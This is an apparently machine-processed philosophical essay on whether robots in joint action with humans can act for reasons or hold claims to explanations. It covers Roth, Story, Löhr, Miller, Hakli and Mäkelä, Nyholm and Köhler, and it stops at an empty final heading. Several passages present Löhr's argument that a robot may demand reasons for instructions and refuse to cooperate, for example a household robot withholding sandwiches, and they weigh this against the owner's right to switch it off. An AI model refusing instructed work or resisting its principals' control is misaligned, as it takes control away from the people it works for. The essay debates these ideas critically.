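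Passing these tests wouldn't show that a robot acts for its partner's reason. A lift goes up because a passenger has a meeting on the fourth floor, and her purpose determines whether it has stopped in the right place, but nobody thinks the lift is acting for her reason. The second robot is much less like a lift, since learning the reason would change what it did in many situations. But Roth starts with a driver who is already acting intentionally, so his explanation of how the driver comes to act for somebody else's reason doesn't establish that the robot acts for reasons at all.

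### Story on directives

Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, applies Roth's idea to directives in general, from military orders to "pass the salt". Philosophers usually say that a directive gives the hearer a reason to act. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that it typically gives him both a reason to do what he is told and a reason not to act on certain other considerations. Story objects that the hearer would still have to work out what all his reasons together support, and directives are useful largely because they spare him that work.

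His example is a phone call from his wife, who needed a document from their apartment. She told him to try the filing cabinet, then under the bed, then a drawer in the coffee table, where he found it. She was thinking about where *he* should look, without having to think about how to get him to look there. He carried out her intentions, so the search exercised her agency as well as his.

Story thinks this also explains why people who give directives are answerable for what others do in following them. If a chief executive knows that profits are falling but tells a press officer to announce that they are rising, the announcement is partly the chief executive's. Someone who only gives advice is not normally answerable in this way for what the other person decides to do.

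If one person's agency can extend through another, the follower may start to look like a tool. Story considers the comparison with a telemanipulator, a mechanical arm for handling hazardous objects at a distance. A skilled operator also thinks about what to pick up, not about how to make the arm do it. But unlike the arm, an employee delivering a parcel has beliefs and intentions of his own, and he will put the parcel down to help someone in urgent need. Story also imagines Eumaeus, who believes that Odysseus, as his king, can decide what Eumaeus will do. When Odysseus tells him to bring the bow, Eumaeus has nothing left to decide. But he may stop and think if he is told to do something outlandish, so Story says his belief doesn't make him an "uncritical robot".

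A robot that only executes spoken commands is a voice-controlled telemanipulator, and its partner acts through it only as they would through any tool. A robot that can recognise when an instruction falls outside what its partner has the authority to decide is more like Eumaeus, Odysseus's swineherd in the Odyssey.

Story also finds a gap in Roth's theory. If Kim tells Jim and Sarah that the three of them are going for a walk, Kim and Jim are committed to each other, and so are Kim and Sarah, but nothing yet commits Jim to Sarah. Story suggests that Jim and Sarah answer to each other because both are carrying out Kim's decision, and because in a group of equals any of them could have made it. The second reason wouldn't apply to two robots that carry a table on a supervisor's instruction and have no authority to direct each other.

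### From entitlement to a claim to be told

In Roth's sense, "the driver is entitled to the navigator's reason" means only that her reason can explain what the driver is doing, not that she has to tell him what it is. Roth introduces the idea for cases in which the follower doesn't have the reason. Similarly, the man with the sofa is entitled to his own reason while he daydreams, and nobody is obliged to remind him of it.

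In the café example, the driver isn't entitled to the navigator's wish to torment her ex as a reason, because it can't explain his turn. But he would resent her most for concealing this reason, particularly as the ex is large and has a temper. He is entitled to the fact about Dunedin and High Street, though he may be happy never to hear it. So a person can be entitled to a reason without having a claim to be told it, and may have a complaint about not being told a reason he isn't entitled to.

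Roth's account suggests an argument that followers have a claim to be told the reason for an instruction, though he doesn't make that argument himself. By saying "turn left", the navigator gets the driver to rely on a conclusion he hasn't checked, and she is committed to him not to undermine it. He is supposed to notice when the plan has gone wrong, but if he knows that High Street is closed and doesn't know that the plan is to use it, he can't see the problem. Suppose he notices something amiss and asks "why left?", and she refuses to answer when she easily could. She then prevents him from correcting the conclusion she has asked him to rely on, which lets him down in much the same way as Sue lets Bob down by dawdling. She would owe the answer to the driver in particular, because he is the one relying on her.

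Roth offers some further support when he says that a follower's entitlement seems to lapse if no possible communication with the person who formed the intention could lead him to understand her reasons. If a navigator will never explain her reasons and the driver has no other way to learn them, he may be merely doing her bidding.

The argument is weakest at this last point. Roth requires that communication be *possible*, and a navigator who says "not now, there's a lorry" has left it possible. If she makes her reasons permanently unavailable, Roth's theory implies that the driver loses his entitlement, and with it his commitment to her to turn. In Hohfeld's terms, he then has a privilege to stop following her, as far as that commitment goes, but the loss doesn't give him a claim to hear why she said "left".

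The appeal to her responsibility does better, but it supports only a narrow claim to an explanation. She is committed to not undermining her conclusion, and she can often meet that commitment without explaining the conclusion, for example by checking the map again. If the driver has no particular doubt, she doesn't undermine it by staying silent. He has a plausible claim only when he has specific grounds for thinking the instruction is mistaken, he can't resolve the doubt without hearing more, and she can tell him without much trouble. Even then, she owes him only enough to settle the doubt. Someone who rejects Roth's step from relying on a conclusion to being let down will also reject this claim.

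Another route draws on Story's argument that people often have special claims against others because those others' actions affect their moral position in ways they can't control. A press officer who unknowingly announces false profits might have had such a claim to be told the truth beforehand. But the argument applies only to followers who have a moral position, and it is doubtful whether a robot has one.

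If the robot carrying the table can act for its partner's reasons at all, the narrow claim doesn't entitle it to an explanation in the missing-reason case, where it has no grounds for doubt, or in the blocked-corridor case, where it already knows what is wrong. The claim does apply in the energy case. The robot can tell that the left-hand route is longer, but not whether its partner has made a mistake or knows something about the shorter route, so it has specific grounds for doubt that she could resolve in a few words. If she is going left only to pass a friend's desk, the robot can't be turning for that reason, but she still owes it an honest answer about whether the detour serves the job.

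## The argument that non-conscious robots can hold claims on their partners

Gilbert traces a partner's standing to a commitment that the parties create together, and Roth traces it to a decision that one of them takes over from the other. With a robot, both accounts raise questions about what goes on inside it, such as whether it can express readiness or act for reasons at all. Löhr starts from the way partners talk. People who cook, build or walk together criticise, praise and apologise to one another all the time. He argues that such talk could be just as appropriate with a robot that feels nothing, and that the robot would then have the claims that the talk presupposes.

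In one of his human examples, Arnold and Anita are cooking soup from an old recipe. If Anita adds too much salt and Arnold criticises her, he assumes that she wasn't entitled to do it. If she chops the onions unusually fast and fine and he praises her, he assumes that she didn't have to. Critics must also be able to justify their criticism. Suppose the two are out walking and Anita complains that Arnold is going too fast. If he objects that she could speed up, she has to explain why she was in a position to criticise him rather than just ask him to slow down. She might say that she can't keep up that pace for long.

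### From useful words to claims

The argument has six steps:

1. In joint activities, what mainly determines whether people use words such as "entitled" and "owes" correctly is the function of those words in their dealings with one another.
2. A primary function of these words is to coordinate cooperation.
3. The words can have that function in dealings with a suitable robot, even one without consciousness.
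4. So people can be using the words correctly when they criticise, praise or apologise to such a robot, or accept criticism from it.
5. Criticism, praise and apology presuppose duties and claims.
6. So the robot has those duties and claims, at least within the joint action.

Löhr supports the second step by describing the functions of criticism, praise and apology. Criticism reminds a partner what the goal requires, or sets out the critic's conditions for continuing to cooperate. Praise encourages him, and an apology signals that he will meet those conditions from now on. Löhr thinks these functions also explain why this vocabulary has survived.

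The first step is a thesis about language, which he doesn't try to prove. He says only that it is "not implausible", which he thinks is enough to make robot rights somewhat plausible. For most of the paper, he concludes only that talk of people and robots owing each other things is no longer nonsense. In a footnote he goes further and says that robots "really can have" these rights, whereas some other authors argue only that people have reason to ascribe rights to robots. This stronger conclusion requires the first step to be true.

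The argument also depends on human partners having such claims, which philosophers dispute. In *Response to Löhr*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) defend their experiments on collective action against his criticisms, but that exchange is about joint action between people, not his argument about robots.

### What a cooperob can do

Nobody gets anywhere by criticising a factory arm, so the third step depends on the robot. Löhr imagines cooperobs, which he thought in 2022 might not exist yet but probably would before long. A cooperob can:

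- assess criticism, by telling justified complaints from unjustified ones
- respond to praise and blame, by keeping up what it does or changing it
- state its own conditions for cooperating, as well as pointing out what would best serve the goal
- refuse to cooperate with someone who doesn't meet those conditions.

Löhr's argument rests mainly on the robot's ability to refuse. Suppose Arnold and a cooperob are building a house, and the cooperob tells him that it will abandon the project if he keeps buying the wrong wood. A planning program could also report that the wood is wrong, but it would carry on with whatever he brought. Because the cooperob can leave, Arnold has reason to offer excuses, explanations and apologies. Löhr also lists a 2023 paper whose title states the same condition, *Robots can and will have interpersonal rights if they can refuse to cooperate with us*.

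Löhr remarks that Arnold might be the one assisting the cooperob on the building site, since unskilled human workers might be cheaper than a highly skilled machine. In another example, the robot answers a customer service line and Arnold keeps talking about politics. A human agent would be entitled to tell him to stick to the topic, and to hang up if he didn't, because he is blocking the line. Löhr asks why the robot should not be entitled to do the same.

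### Telling Anita to speed up

Löhr's central case is a walk, and the energy case is modelled on it. Arnold tells a robot called Anita to speed up without giving a reason, although they both work for a third party who wants speed and low energy use. If Anita were a mere tool, his words would work like an accelerator pedal. But Löhr thinks that a cooperob can justifiably demand to know why it should speed up and use more energy when Arnold could slow down.

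The two halves of that goal are in conflict. If Anita speeds up, they use more charge, and if Arnold slows down, they lose time, so Anita can't work out from the goal alone which of them should adjust. Arnold may know they are running late, or he may just like walking fast, and only the first would be a good reason for her to speed up. A tool with an energy meter could also warn him that going faster uses more charge, but it would still speed up. A cooperob can wait until he gives a reason that is good by the standard they share.

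Löhr argues that people would say a human Anita had standing to make this demand, so they aren't wrong to say it of the robot. But they wouldn't always say it of a human. Löhr observes in a later paper, *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, that a legitimate order obliges the hearer without further justification, and that if it needed one it would be a request. A human Anita who had agreed to let Arnold set the pace might therefore have no claim to a reason. In the original case, the two work for the same third party, and nothing suggests that Arnold is in charge. The case supports a claim to a reason between colleagues who share a standard, but not against everyone with the authority to instruct a robot.

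When the person carrying the table chooses the longer route, the situation is much the same, so on this view a cooperob could demand to know why. Löhr argues separately that such duties are owed to the robot, not to its owner. When an instruction merely lacks a stated reason, it doesn't seem to breach any standard the partners share, and asking "why left?" looks more like a request than a demand.

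### The robot that stops making sandwiches

In another case, Anita is a household robot that cooks, washes up and protects the property. John, a member of the family, pushes Anita in a way that might damage it. Anita tells him to stop if he wants it to go on making him sandwiches, but he keeps pushing. Anita stores the event, links it to his face and avoids him. When he asks for a sandwich, Anita declines and gets on with its other goals. If John apologises and promises to behave better, Anita changes his status and makes the sandwich. If he eats it and then pushes Anita again, he will need to offer much more than an apology.

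Löhr thinks it is natural and appropriate to say that John wasn't entitled to push Anita, and that Anita was entitled not to be pushed. These words make explicit the robot's condition for cooperating, even though the robot isn't angry or in pain.

John's offence differs in kind from Arnold's silence about the pace. According to the PhilPeople abstract of a 2024 paper, Löhr distinguishes failing to do one's part in a joint action from failing to respect one's collaborators. John seems to fail in the second way, since his only part is to eat the sandwich. But if the complaint is about respect, a critic will ask whether anyone can disrespect a machine that feels nothing, or only mishandle it.

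### Rights the cooperob lacks

Löhr doesn't think a cooperob would have human rights, or rights to vote, speak freely, start a family or be safe from harm. Someone could still own it and switch it off, and the owner would remain responsible if it broke other people's things. His argument also doesn't need joint action in the full sense, because weaker cooperation, such as playing tennis with a robot, is enough.

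It is odd that a robot with no right to be safe from harm could be entitled not to be pushed. These claims are consistent only if the entitlement comes from the cooperation. John then wrongs Anita by pushing it because he is its partner, while a burglar who knocks it over wrongs only the owner. But this means that the same shove can wrong the robot or not, depending on whether the person has been working with it.

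The owner's right to switch the robot off creates a bigger problem. Suppose Arnold owns the robot Anita and turns it off in the middle of the walk because he is tired of its questions. If he has a privilege to do this, Anita has no claim that he refrain, and he could end its standing to demand reasons whenever he lost patience.

But owning something can involve different kinds of right. In the MIT Press Reader's *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, David Gunkel explains that a right to property, such as a toaster, can be a claim against other people, an exclusive privilege of use, or a combination of the two. If Arnold's right is only a claim that other people leave Anita alone, he could own Anita and still be obliged to say something to it before switching it off. Löhr doesn't say which kind of right he means. The difficulty is smaller when the partner isn't the owner, because a removal worker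 has no right to switch off the building manager's robot to avoid answering it.

### Does the robot need to be conscious?

Löhr argues that a partner need not be conscious to hold claims. He uses the philosophical zombie, an idea made well known by the philosopher David Chalmers, which is a being that behaves like an ordinary person but has no conscious experience. If the human Anita were a zombie, Löhr thinks that, at least at first sight, Arnold would still not be entitled to cheat her at chess or turn up late without apologising. He then imagines that Anita is a robot that behaves just like an ordinary human being, and asks why the robot should lack these entitlements if the zombie has them.

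The first half of the argument relies on an intuition that is hard to isolate. Someone who tries to imagine a zombie will probably imagine a woman who minds being kept waiting. Arnold also couldn't tell from her behaviour that she was a zombie, so he would be wise to keep apologising whether or not he owed her an apology.

Suppose he knows for certain that she is a zombie. Moving his king two squares is still illegal, but it would also be illegal against a chess computer, and it doesn't follow that he owes it to the computer to play fair. It is less clear whether he still has a reason to apologise. He doesn't if the purpose is to acknowledge that he has hurt someone, but he does if the purpose is to get her to play with him again. People's intuitions about the zombie will probably depend on which of these they already think apologies are for.

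Philosophers who think that claims protect interests may reject the intuition altogether. Löhr quotes the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn, who say that two language models have no interests of their own, so nothing can be good or bad for them. If interests require experience, the zombie has none either. Löhr could reply that a cooperob has goals and can do better or worse at reaching them. But when he discusses a robot that Arnold abandons on a hike, he defends its demand for notice partly by saying that such robots are valuable and expensive, which sounds more like the owner's interest than the robot's.

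The step from the zombie to the robot is weaker still. Löhr's zombie is a biological human who lacks only experience. She has a human brain, including whatever enables people to weigh an excuse or remember a promise. A robot might produce the same behaviour in a quite different way. Someone could therefore agree that the zombie has claims but deny that the robot does, for some reason unrelated to consciousness. Some philosophers also think that anything with a working human brain must be conscious. They would reject the zombie as impossible, though they might then accept that a robot organised like a human brain was conscious too.

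Löhr adds that we can easily imagine societies that have no concept of consciousness but still use a rich vocabulary of obligation. That is true, but a practice can depend on something its participants have never thought about. For example, people lit fires for thousands of years without a concept of oxygen.

He can find better support in the kinds of reasons partners give. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which discusses AI systems in terms of John Rawls's political philosophy, points out that people can justify things to one another without mentioning experience. A citizen could argue that some public spending violates Rawls's difference principle (roughly, that inequalities must benefit the worst off) without saying how anyone feels. Similarly, "this route uses charge that we agreed to save" is a complete objection to a detour, whoever makes it.

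However, the citizen has feelings even if she leaves them out of her argument, and they may be part of why others owe her an answer. The example shows that a demand needn't be about experience, but whether the one making it must be conscious depends on what makes a duty owed to someone. If standing comes from a joint commitment, Gilbert's definitions don't require consciousness. If it comes from interests that only conscious beings have, a cooperob has no claims. The zombie argument gives no reason to prefer either theory.

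### Useful talk can be false

People might cooperate better with robots by saying "you owe Anita an explanation" even though Anita has no claim to one. Similarly, a driver who says that her car doesn't like cold mornings tells the mechanic something useful, though neither of them thinks the car has dislikes. Löhr and Dennis (2025) subtitled their paper *How robot "rights" can improve human well-being*. Improved well-being would be a reason to talk about robots this way, but it wouldn't make the talk true.

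In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer offer an account of how talk of a robot's claims could work without being literally true. They note that people talk to social robots and join in activities with them as if the robots were humans or pets, and they suggest that people do this because they treat the robots as depictions of social agents. A theatre audience can properly say that Hamlet owes Ophelia an apology, although the actor owes his colleague nothing. On this reading, robot Anita's standing belongs to a character that the machine depicts.

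The comparison with fiction isn't perfect. *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots* (2023), a commentary on their paper, observes that some people's feelings about robots motivate them as non-fictional emotions do, and suggests two ways to explain this while keeping the depiction theory. In any case, strong feelings about Anita wouldn't show that anyone owed it an explanation.

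Löhr's best reply is that claims between partners depend on what people say and do, unlike the movements of stars, which are the same whatever sailors say. A chess club's president, for example, holds office because the members declared her president. If partners' claims are like her office, they exist once people and robots have a working practice of making demands, answering them and apologising, and there is no fact independent of that practice that could make useful talk about them false.

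This reply only works if the robot can do what the practice involves. A chess club could declare a cat its president, but the cat couldn't chair meetings. So the more Löhr relies on the practice to make the claims real, the more his argument depends on the cooperob's abilities. The philosopher Seumas Miller would object at an earlier step, because he thinks institutional rights and duties like these often depend on moral ones, which robots lack if they aren't moral agents.

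A different objection is that the language of obligation loses much of its function when people direct it at robots. In *Robots and moral obligations*, Smakman (2016) argues that people have reason to keep concepts such as moral obligation because they use them to assess an agent, take a stand, and motivate and reinforce behaviour. He says robots don't need this because they are completely rational. For example, if a robot already knows that a detour wastes charge, telling it that it also owes its partner not to take the detour adds nothing.

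That objection is stronger against robots' duties than against their claims. When somebody tells Arnold "you owe Anita an explanation", Arnold is the one who needs motivating. Löhr also describes robots that learn from praise and criticism, so they may need the reinforcement after all.

Talk can do moral harm even when it is useful. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) argues that people debase themselves when they show chatbots the respect due to equals. The paper is about current chatbots, and Löhr could reply that explaining a detour to a cooperob is far from treating it as an equal. That reply works only if the robot's claims stay as limited as he says.

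### Whose refusal is it?

Critics can argue that Anita's refusal to make John a sandwich may really be the manufacturer's, since Löhr says that Anita is programmed to remember the pushing, to avoid John and to take him back after an apology. Similarly, a hire scooter slows down in a park however hard the rider presses the throttle. The rider may be annoyed with the scooter, but the rule comes from the council or the hire company.

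*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* sharpens the objection by distinguishing reasons that explain what someone does from reasons someone acts for. If a man misses a lecture because he overslept, the oversleeping explains his absence, but he didn't stay away for that reason. If he goes to the doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he does act for that reason. John's pushing explains why Anita makes no sandwich, but the critic doubts that it is Anita's reason for refusing.

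Löhr's later work on chatbots suggests a reply. Some philosophers think a chatbot speaks only as a proxy for the people or company behind it. Löhr accepts this for simple assistants. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and gets socks, she should complain to Amazon. But he also imagines an Alexa 2.0 that goes on learning from its user. She tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and remind her that the product is still learning. Amazon didn't choose this result and couldn't have predicted it, so Löhr thinks it makes no sense to hold the company responsible. People must then either extend the notion of responsibility to the chatbot, which he prefers, or conclude that it doesn't really speak. In a 2026 paper, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, he again argues that no human can be held responsible for most of what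 a chatbot says.

If Anita had learned over months in the house whom to work with, the manufacturer could say much the same about its refusals. But the sandwich robot, as Löhr describes it, follows rules that somebody gave it, so it looks more like the simple Alexa. And even if learning shows that a refusal isn't the designer's, it doesn't follow that the refusal is the robot's. Löhr repeats an example from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in which a lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer didn't decide to leave him there, but nobody would say that the lift had refused to fetch him.

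A ticket machine doesn't learn, but it displays conditions and refuses anyone who doesn't meet them. A passenger who jumps the barrier wrongs the railway company, not the machine. Adding memory and forgiveness wouldn't change this. A spam filter can learn to block a sender and later let his messages through again, but the sender owes the filter nothing.

Löhr's best answer is that a cooperob can also assess criticism. Suppose John tells Anita, a cooperob, that he pushed it to get it out of the way of a falling pan. If Anita only detects signs of remorse, it will keep refusing until he says sorry, just as a ticket machine withholds a ticket until someone inserts coins. If it can recognise that he has nothing to apologise for, it will drop the complaint because John has given it a reason, which he could not do with a ticket machine.

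The same test applies to Arnold. If he says "speed up, the shop shuts at five", a cooperob should be able to work out whether the shop matters to their job, and object if it doesn't. A robot that could do this would give Arnold a good reason to explain himself. To show that Arnold also wrongs the robot by not explaining himself, Löhr still needs the first step of his argument, that the function of words like "owes" determines when people use them correctly.

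## The argument that robots are instruments and hold no claims

Löhr's cooperob is imaginary. A critic can accept everything he says about it and still hold the ordinary view that the robots people actually work with are tools and that nobody owes them reasons.

Miller (2025) defends such a view in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*. He uses a theory of joint action that requires less of participants than Gilbert's does, but still finds that existing robots do not meet its conditions.

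### Two movers and a piano

Two men lift a piano onto a truck, one at each end. On Miller's collective end theory, they act jointly because each aims at the same result and neither can achieve it alone. The theory refers only to the aims and beliefs of individuals. If A does x and B does y, their actions make up a joint action if and only if:

1. A does x intentionally and B does y intentionally.
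2. Each acts if and only if he believes that the other has acted, is acting or will act.
3. Both have the same end, and each acts in order to realise it.
4. Both truly and mutually believe that each is doing his part.
5. Both truly and mutually believe that conditions 2 and 3 hold.

The second condition applies only to actions done for the shared goal. If A also wants some exercise, he might lift his end of the piano whatever B does, but he wouldn't be doing it to get the piano onto the truck.

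A collective end requires people's aims to depend on each other, not just that they want the same thing. Miller imagines two soldiers who both fire at a drone that is shooting at them. Both want it destroyed, but either could shoot it down alone, so neither one's aim depends on the other's. The movers' aims do depend on each other, since it would be pointless for one man to try to load the piano by lifting one end.

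If robots replace both men, Miller thinks much of this description still fits. Each robot does its part to serve a function, getting the piano onto the truck. The robots adjust to each other, and neither directs or merely assists the other. This differs from a relay in which one robot carries pianos to the truck and another lifts whatever it finds there. But Miller denies that robots have intentions or beliefs, which he thinks a being can have only if it could, at least in principle, be conscious of them. People also chose the robots' function. Miller therefore calls what the robots do a "joint doing", which is analogous to joint action. When a person and a robot lift the piano together, she acts for an end and the robot serves a function, and getting the piano onto the truck fulfils both.

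Miller's definition of joint action contains no moral concepts. The only standard joint action necessarily involves is success or failure, which also applies to a car's brakes. So if two human movers owe each other explanations, the obligation must come from something else, such as their jobs or morality in general. Miller argues that robots can't acquire claims from either source.

### Authority and control

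Miller distinguishes organisational roles from institutional ones. An organisational role is a place in a structure of tasks, and he thinks a robot could fill a simple one, such as moving furniture around a warehouse. An institutional role, such as police officer or teacher, also comes with rights and duties, which derive partly from the good the institution exists to provide. An officer's right to make arrests, for example, derives partly from the community's need for security.

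Miller argues that a person who gives a robot a spoken command is controlling it, not exercising authority over it. A manager with institutional authority over a worker has legitimate power over him for some range of tasks, whereas a crane operator has only causal control over the crane. Authority brings rights and duties, which often depend on moral rights and duties. Existing robots can't recognise a moral duty or act because of one, so Miller concludes that they can't have moral duties. It follows that nobody has authority over a robot, however reliably it carries out commands.

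A robot can be an instrument even if engineers make it accept instructions only from registered staff, and only about its job. A lock, too, opens only for the right key. If a thief steals the manager's password, the robot follows his instructions for the same reason it followed hers. A human worker who discovered the fraud would realise that the thief had never had any right to give instructions.

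Miller says that robots can't morally justify their conduct to an authority, so only the people who design, own or operate them are accountable for it. He doesn't discuss robots that question their instructions, but his argument also applies to them. A worker can ask his manager to justify an order partly because the order is supposed to bind him and because he may have to answer for carrying it out. If an instruction doesn't bind a robot and the robot will never have to answer for following it, neither of these reasons for explaining the instruction applies.

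The argument has two gaps. Miller says that institutional rights and duties depend on moral ones "frequently, if not invariably", so a robot might still have institutional rights and duties that don't depend on moral ones, such as those created by a rule about who calls the turns. More importantly, a being can have claims without having duties. A newborn baby can't obey or disobey anyone, but other people have many duties to it. The argument about authority shows at most that the robot has no duty to turn left, and leaves open whether the person has a duty to explain.

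Miller closes this second gap with a different premise, that robots feel neither pleasure nor pain and care about nothing, including themselves. He concludes that they have nothing that could ground a moral right, as an animal's capacity for pain might. In his view, one robot can replace another without moral loss. Many readers will agree with him about the robots of 2024, but he asserts the premise more than he argues for it, and his denial that robots hold claims depends on it much more than on what he says about authority.

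### Orders that need interpreting

People often have to work out what an order requires. Miller's example is the aim of winning the Second World War, which did not settle whether to drop atomic bombs. President Truman and others decided that very late, and planners, scientists and pilots made further judgments. Miller thinks nobody could have predicted these decisions in any detail from the way people had used earlier bombs. He argues that robots can select means to the ends people give them, but can't help decide what those ends amount to.

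The building manager's wish to save charge is similarly vague, since it is unclear whether it rules out a detour that lets someone in a wheelchair pass. A human carrier would weigh the extra charge against the person's need to pass. On Miller's view, a robot needs a measurable substitute, such as a rule to query any route more than ten metres longer than the shortest one.

He doubts that such substitutes work where morality is involved. A military robot might follow a rule against firing at bipeds without a weapon or a certain kind of uniform, instead of the principle that it must not kill innocent people. Spies and terrorists can get around the rule by changing their clothes. Moral principles also depend on one another. Whether an attack puts civilians at *unnecessary* risk depends on whether the attack is militarily necessary, so no single rule can replace the principle that protects them.

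In the corridor, the ten-metre rule would make the robot ask "why left?" when the person was giving way to the wheelchair, but not if she went nine metres out of her way to show the robot to a friend. The robot is reporting a measurement in the form of a question, not judging that she has departed from the terms of the job, and it is hard to see how a measurement could oblige her to answer.

### Ends that came from someone else

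In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers will one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their own values. They still doubt that these robots would be morally responsible for their actions, because of how the robots acquired those abilities. Their objection is therefore meant to hold however capable robots become.

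The argument relies on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of thought, values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who instill Ann's values in Beth and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth now loves the long hours and, like Ann, approves of her life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

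Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, return to the argument that a robot's history counts against it even if it has every capacity that moral agency requires. They think that robots are more like Beth. In Mele's terms, a value is compelled, roughly, if the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange this herself. A robot that learns from experience may surprise its designers, but it would do nothing without an objective, such as a reward function to maximise. Its designers supply this objective, and the robot can't give it up. By contrast, Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values, becomes a mercenary, and after years of killing rejects almost everything he believed and joins the peace movement.

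An obvious objection is that nobody chooses their genes or their parents. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of outside influence matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. But they also say that the source of compulsion need not be an agent. People can't get rid of their aversion to pain, and it guides much of what they learn. If evolution can compel values too, it is harder to distinguish people from robots. Perhaps the mercenary could change because he had several such drives and could set one against another. A robot with competing objectives might then do something similar.

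In his talk at the Collective Intentionality Conference, Hakli argued that because robots lack autonomy, they are, strictly speaking, not subject to norms or obligations, are not proper objects of trust and do not take part in joint action. But he allowed that people can take a "social stance" towards them, treating them as partners because it is useful. This extends Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which people predict what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone who took the social stance might well explain a detour to a robot, but only as a way to get the table moved.

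If robots can't be bound by commitments, they can't be parties to Gilbert's joint commitments or get standing from them. But Beth's case casts doubt on the step from lacking autonomy to lacking claims. Suppose that after the brainwashing she and a colleague agree to write a paper together, and he drops it without a word. He surely owes her an explanation, even if she isn't responsible for wanting to work every weekend. If she keeps this claim because she is still a person with feelings that he can hurt, then her history doesn't matter to it, and Hakli and Mäkelä have granted feelings to the robot as well. Even if their argument shows that such a robot isn't to blame for what it does, it doesn't show that nobody owes the robot anything.

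### Collaborators or instruments?

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) is about a different problem, which is who is responsible when a self-driving car or military robot kills someone. Some philosophers worry that nobody is, because the machine acted independently and isn't itself fit to be held responsible. Nyholm replies that these machines do act, but not on their own.

Nyholm distinguishes several kinds of agency. A very simple robot pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. A self-driving car also follows rules, under the supervision of someone who can stop it, take over or update its software. Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child playing with toys while the parents watch is acting individually, because playing was the child's own idea. If a parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to make sure it is done properly, the two are collaborating,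 even though the child does most of the work. The car is like the child raking leaves, because someone else decided that it should go to the grocery store. Nyholm concludes that the car and its supervisor are collaborating and that the responsibility belongs to the human side. Similarly, if an adult gets a child to help rob a bank, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun.

On Nyholm's collaborative view, nobody owes a car a reason, even though collaborators usually owe each other things. Responsible agency, as he describes it, requires the ability to understand criticism and to defend or change one's conduct on the basis of principles. People with this ability are on a more equal footing and can't simply order each other around. He says of such agents that "we owe each other justifications", and he denies that cars are among them.

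Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts Nyholm's account of supervised agency. He even counts AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, as an agent, because it represents the state of the board and makes moves in order to win. But he denies that being supervised amounts to collaborating. He thinks Bratman's theory of joint action is the most promising one for including a self-driving car. It requires, roughly, that each party intend that they do something together, that their plans for doing it fit together, and that all this be common knowledge. A passenger can get home without any of these conditions being met, because the car intends to reach an address and the passenger intends to use the car to get home, but neither has to intend that the two of them drive there.

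Nyholm has in mind collaboration in which one party is in charge, so Köhler also considers Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's theory to such groups. In Shapiro's account, the party with authority intends the other to adopt her orders as part of his own plans, he intends to adopt them, and both know this. Authority changes how their plans come to fit together, but they still need a shared intention, which the car and its passenger do not need.

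Köhler instead proposes that people use the car as an instrument, as they already use some other agents, such as horses for travel, dogs to find drugs and cats to catch mice. Responsibility in these cases follows familiar norms. For example, whoever trains a police dog must train it well and tell its users about the risks, and the handler must keep it from harming bystanders. Köhler would apply stricter versions of these norms to AI, because people have more control over it than over animals.

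Köhler leaves open whether an AI with the right design could share an intention, and his argument suits a car better than a robot carrying a table. A passenger can take very little part in the driving, but a person holding one end of a table has to keep adjusting to whoever holds the other. Still, a rider and her horse constantly adjust to each other, and few people would infer from this that they share a plan.

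Whether an instrument can be owed anything is a separate question. A rider uses her horse to get across country, and many people would say that she owes it water when they arrive. Köhler accepts that children's interests plausibly matter morally even when an adult is using the child as an instrument, but he adds that current AI probably has no such interests. As in Miller's argument, the conclusion that robots hold no claims depends on their lack of interests.

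### What the robot's question amounts to

On the instrument view, a robot's "why left?" is only a prompt for input, but ignoring it may still be wrong. If a drug dog stops at a suitcase, its handler owes it to the public to look inside. Suppose the robot's makers programmed it to question detours because earlier models had blocked fire exits. Someone who silences the question and carries on may then wrong the people who need the exit. But if she is moving her own table through her own empty house, she can switch the questions off permanently without wronging anyone.

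The view also treats a robot's refusals as the behaviour of an instrument. A robot that won't push a table into a stack of crates has a safety stop, like a lift whose doors won't close on someone's arm. If it won't turn when the way is clear, it has a fault, and the person should ring the maker instead of trying to persuade it. If its owner switches it off halfway down the corridor, she may leave the manager with a stranded table, but she need not give the robot notice. This view is simpler than Löhr's, because Löhr has to explain how someone can own a partner, be free to switch it off, and still owe it a reason.

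### Claims that are not moral

Miller and Köhler both appeal to robots' lack of moral agency. But on Gilbert's account, a partner's standing isn't moral, so a robot might have it without being a moral agent.

Köhler anticipates this in a footnote. He accepts that Gilbert's obligations aren't moral ones, but says they are so similar, for example in exposing people to criticism when they breach them, that only beings with the capacities for moral agency can have them. But being open to criticism requires being able to understand and respond to it, while moral agency may require much more, such as sympathy or guilt. A bridge player with no conscience might keep to the bidding system he agreed with his partner because he likes to win. He would know that she would have a complaint if he ignored the system, and he would seem entitled to complain if she did. Köhler also takes no position on which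 capacities moral agency requires, and he assumes without argument that current AI lacks some of them. He therefore can't show that the capacities AI lacks are the ones a joint commitment needs.

The bridge player example suggests that lacking moral agency isn't enough by itself to exclude a partner. It doesn't settle the matter for robots, though, because the player has a stake in the game and a robot may have no stake in what happens to the table.

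Miller can resist the objection more easily, because on his theory joint action creates no claims of its own, moral or otherwise, for people or for robots. Anyone who wants to use Gilbert's non-moral claims against him must first show that acting together produces them.

### Robots that can argue back

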